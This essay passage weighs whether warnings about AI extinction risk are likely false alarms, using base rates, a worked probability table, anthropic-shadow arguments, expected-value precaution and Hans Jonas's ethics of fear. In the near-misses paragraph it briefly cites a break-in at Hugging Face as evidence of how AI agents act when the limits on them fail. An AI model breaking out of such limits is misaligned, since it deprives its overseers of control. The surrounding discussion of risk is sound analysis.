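The fear of coffee had some basis. Rulers worried that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and people did. In a 2025 essay, "The Doomers Were Right", algon33 makes the same point about a series of supposedly foolish warnings. Socrates said that writing would weaken people's memories, and hardly anyone now recites epic poems by heart. Machines did put textile workers out of work. The essay also claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but gives no evidence.

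The blogger admits that the worriers were not entirely right. They often predicted ruin when they should have predicted a specific loss, and they missed benefits that, in the blogger's view, made books and looms worth having. But that judgment comes from people who grew up with the results. Our ancestors might think we are much worse off because we no longer sing together in the evenings or let children roam alone.

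If this reading of the past is correct, warnings about AI are probably roughly right about the kind of change and too gloomy about its size. That offers some comfort about jobs or schools but less about extinction, because past losses were bearable partly thanks to people adapting to them, and extinction would leave nobody to adapt.

Some people who worry about AI have called for a proper dataset of past alarms to replace these competing anecdotes. It would record whether people working on a technology thought it dangerous, and whether their claims could have withstood scrutiny at the time. Hansen and Tickner's collection of 88 alleged false alarms is the closest thing so far, but it cannot supply a base rate because it draws mainly on critics of regulation. They also give two reasons to be careful with any such list. Industry representatives invited to submit cases of needless precaution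 for an earlier volume produced no suitable ones. And some companies have recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on evidence against their products, which can make a danger look like a false alarm.

### When the makers give the warning

A dataset of this kind would help because alarms differ in who raises them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 in every 100 alarms are true, and that the makers of a technology join in the warning in 60 per cent of the true cases and 10 per cent of the false ones. A thousand alarms would then divide as follows:

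| | Makers warned | Makers did not warn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 alarms in which the makers joined, 30 are true. A warning from the makers therefore raises the probability that an alarm is true from 5 to 24 per cent, but the alarm is still probably false. Sceptics tend to keep citing the 5 per cent despite this evidence, while believers tend to treat the makers' warning as decisive and forget how many false alarms there were to begin with.

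Nobody has measured how often makers join true alarms or false ones, and the result depends heavily on both rates. If makers joined 30 per cent of false alarms rather than 10, perhaps because alarming talk attracted investors, the result would fall from 24 per cent to less than 10. The few real cases with known outcomes are not much help. Atomic scientists correctly warned of an arms race, the scientists who first spliced genes were probably wrong about epidemics, and the companies that sold leaded petrol did not warn anyone of its dangers.

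Repeated warnings are also easy to overcount. Fortune (2026) observed that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", more senior people had already said much the same at least four times since 2023. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, but its argument was not obviously new, and the size of its audience does not make the warning more likely to be right. In the example above, two warnings from makers who had reached their conclusions independently would raise the chance to 65 per cent. But researchers who work at a handful of companies and read one another's papers are far from independent, so their fifth warning adds much less than their first.

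### What survivors can learn from surviving

Nobody would be left to record that an alarm about human extinction had come true. Suppose humanity has faced 20 separate dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. Yet any survivors would look back on 20 alarms and no extinctions, just as they would if every danger had been imaginary.

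*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people who judge by the past systematically underestimate the likelihood of catastrophes that leave no observers. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had gone further in 2005. They wrote that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long does not let us rule out, with 99 per cent confidence, even the possibility that a typical neighbourhood of the universe is sterilised every thousand years. However common such disasters are, observers can only find themselves in places that have escaped them. *Cold Button Issues* used this argument against Briggs and remarked that, for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job.

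In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas says he thinks this is a mistake. He imagines a planet where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and each eruption may end all life. Someone in a late generation counts the past eruptions to estimate how often they happen. Among planets with the same rate of eruptions, those that still have people have had fewer eruptions than average, so the count will tend to be too low. But most planets with frequent eruptions no longer have life, so anyone alive is more likely to live on one where eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, and that over a long history the plain count is a reliable guide.

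He uses a study of diet to explain the difference. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none has had a fatal heart attack, but will learn nothing about the diet. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, he would have learned a great deal. The dispute is largely about which group humanity resembles. Thomas thinks our survival so far is evidence we should use.

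In the comments on the blog post, a reader made the same argument with a coin and a blue tile that might turn red whenever the coin lands heads. On average, people whose tiles stay blue have seen too few heads, but counting heads is still the right way for them to estimate the coin's bias. The blogger replied by imagining an assassin who kills everyone about to get more heads than average, so that the survivors know their estimates are too low. The reply fails because the assassin has to know the average to choose his victims, so being spared gives the survivors information that their own count does not. Surviving volcanoes gives people no such extra information, because whom an eruption kills does not depend on the average eruption rate.

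Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, which helps the sceptic. Someone might start by thinking it equally likely that the 20 dangers each carried a 10 per cent risk or that they each carried a 0.1 per cent risk. After surviving all 20, that person should put the chance of the higher figure at only 11 per cent. If survival were no evidence, the chance would still be 50 per cent.

Even so, 20 survivals don't prove much. They count against a risk above about 14 per cent each time, because the chance of surviving all 20 would then have been less than 5 per cent. Ruling out a risk above 1 per cent by the same standard would take 299 survivals. Very few past alarms concerned something that could have killed everyone, so coffee, jazz and saccharin don't count towards that total. The volcano's past is informative because the next eruption will resemble the earlier ones, but Thomas himself notes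 that we have little to go on when a new technology could cause a new kind of catastrophe.

Near misses are a better source of evidence, because people survive to study them. Another commenter pointed out that scientists know of few, if any, near misses with total extinction, which is mildly reassuring about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes. For AI, the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence about how agents behave when the limits on them fail, though it came nowhere near causing extinction.

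### When a false alarm is worth raising

An alarm can be justified even if it is probably false, which is why people put up with smoke detectors that go off when they make toast. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 1,000. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 0.1 per cent. A government that took this precaution against 100 separate dangers, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening, would spend 100 and prevent losses of 1,000 on average. About 99 of its 100 alarms would be false, and critics could accurately list them.

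American officials reasoned this way about swine flu in 1976. According to Hansen and Tickner, the vaccine was to cost about $135 million, while the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had prevented losses on that scale, it would have been worth buying as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 2 to 3.5 per cent. The officials had some reason to think the chance was higher, since a new strain of flu had never before appeared without causing a major epidemic. They were wrong about the epidemic, but their larger mistake was to count only the price of the vaccine and leave out the lawsuits and the nerve disease that some people seem to have developed because of the programme.

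People sometimes still disagree decades later about how much harm a precaution did. One claim is that exaggerated fear of nuclear power halted reactor building in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. If so, the precaution did serious damage. Hansen and Tickner reply that electricity companies were already giving up on reactors for financial reasons before the accident. By late 1975, the companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine.

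Acting on the fear of AI could also do a lot of harm. Schneier on Security (2023) warned that a dogmatic believer in the overriding importance of the far future would willingly sacrifice people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. This objection is much weaker when a precaution would do little harm. In the illustration, a precaution that does 1 unit of harm is worth taking even at the 0.38 per cent chance of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022. One that does 100 units of harm needs a 10 per cent chance, and the AI specialists in the same exercise gave only 3 per cent. So two people can agree about the danger and still reasonably disagree about whether to keep the most advanced models off outside networks or stop developing them altogether.

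Another objection is that the arithmetic has no natural limit. If the loss is a trillion instead of 1,000, a chance of one in a trillion is enough to justify the precaution. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward. You hardly believe him, but he can always increase the reward until even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to make paying worthwhile. Alexander concedes that multiplying small chances by huge disasters becomes this kind of reasoning at the extremes, and that "nobody has a good theory of where the tails begin".

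A practical reply, though not a theory, is that any action has some tiny imaginable chance of ending in catastrophe, including the precaution itself. Halting AI, for example, might prevent a discovery that would have saved humanity from a plague. When nobody has evidence for either possibility, comparing the two vast numbers is no help in deciding, and people should ignore both. A chance of 0.38 or 3 per cent is not tiny in this sense, and people buy insurance against less likely events. But the weight an estimate deserves depends on the grounds for it, and an estimate of 3 per cent without any grounds deserves no more weight than the robber's promise.

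### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that calculation was the wrong approach when humanity itself was at risk. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology had outgrown people's ability to foresee its effects. Because the stakes were so high and the forecasts so poor, he proposed a rule "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes the principle behind this rule, that the existence or essence of humanity as a whole must never be a stake in a gamble.

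Jonas believed that fear also teaches people what they value. He wrote that we recognise what we don't want much sooner than what we want, so moral philosophers should consult our fears before our wishes. He called this the heuristics of fear, a heuristic being an aid to discovery. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) explains that Jonas considered fear an extremely useful place to start the search for what is good, but did not think it should settle the question or grow so strong that people could not act.

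The weak point in Jonas's rule is the word "never", because nearly every important choice, including doing nothing, carries some remote risk to humanity. If one forecaster predicts doom from building advanced AI and another predicts doom from lacking it when the next plague comes, the rule gives both predictions priority. Someone then has to compare how likely each is, which is the calculation Jonas hoped to avoid.

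Jonas also defended prophets of doom against hindsight. In a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, he wrote that the purpose of such a prophecy is to prevent what it foretells, so it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists later because things did not turn out so badly. An editor who introduced his essay *The Heuristics of Fear* called him "a Cassandra in reverse". Apollo condemned Cassandra, the Trojan princess, to make true prophecies that nobody believed, whereas Jonas hoped people would believe his and so make them false.

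The defence that a warning prevented the disaster is fair to the chemists who warned about the ozone layer. Applied to every warning, it is too generous, because anyone whose predicted disaster never came could claim to have prevented it. An alarmist should get credit for prevention only where someone can trace how the warning changed what people did and how that reduced the danger.

In his most troubling passage, Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices he thought necessary, and discussed both a benign tyranny and Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Some scholars have accused him of favouring tyranny. Dinneen thinks that Jonas meant these suggestions to frighten readers into changing voluntarily while they still could, and Franzini Tibaldeo similarly reads them as provocations. Even if they are right, experts who exaggerate in a good cause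 will back more false alarms, and the public will learn less from their warnings. In the earlier illustration, this change lowered the figure from 24 per cent to less than 10.

Seneca told Lucilius to lean towards hope when the evidence was unclear. This seems to be the opposite of Jonas's advice, but the two were writing about different fears. Dinneen shows that Jonas distinguished the fear of one's own death, which comes without effort, from fear for future generations, which people have to cultivate because they will not share those generations' fate. Lucilius had too much of the first kind, while governments and companies usually have too little of the second.

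Seneca's advice therefore suits a person who can do nothing about a danger. A nurse in Leeds who lies awake worrying about what a laboratory in California may build makes nobody safer. A government is more like the town council that has to pay for a fire watch, so Jonas's rule suits it better, at least as a reason to investigate the worse forecast first and take cheap precautions meanwhile. The gene-splicing scientists did roughly this when they paused their work, tested whether their fear was justified, and then relaxed the rules.

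A society can guard against a danger without frightening its citizens. The Dutch maintain their sea defences even when most people in Rotterdam aren't worried about the sea, because a few people have the job of worrying about it. The position is hardest for someone like Coxon, who has his own peace of mind to protect but, until he resigns, is also one of the people whose job is to watch for danger.
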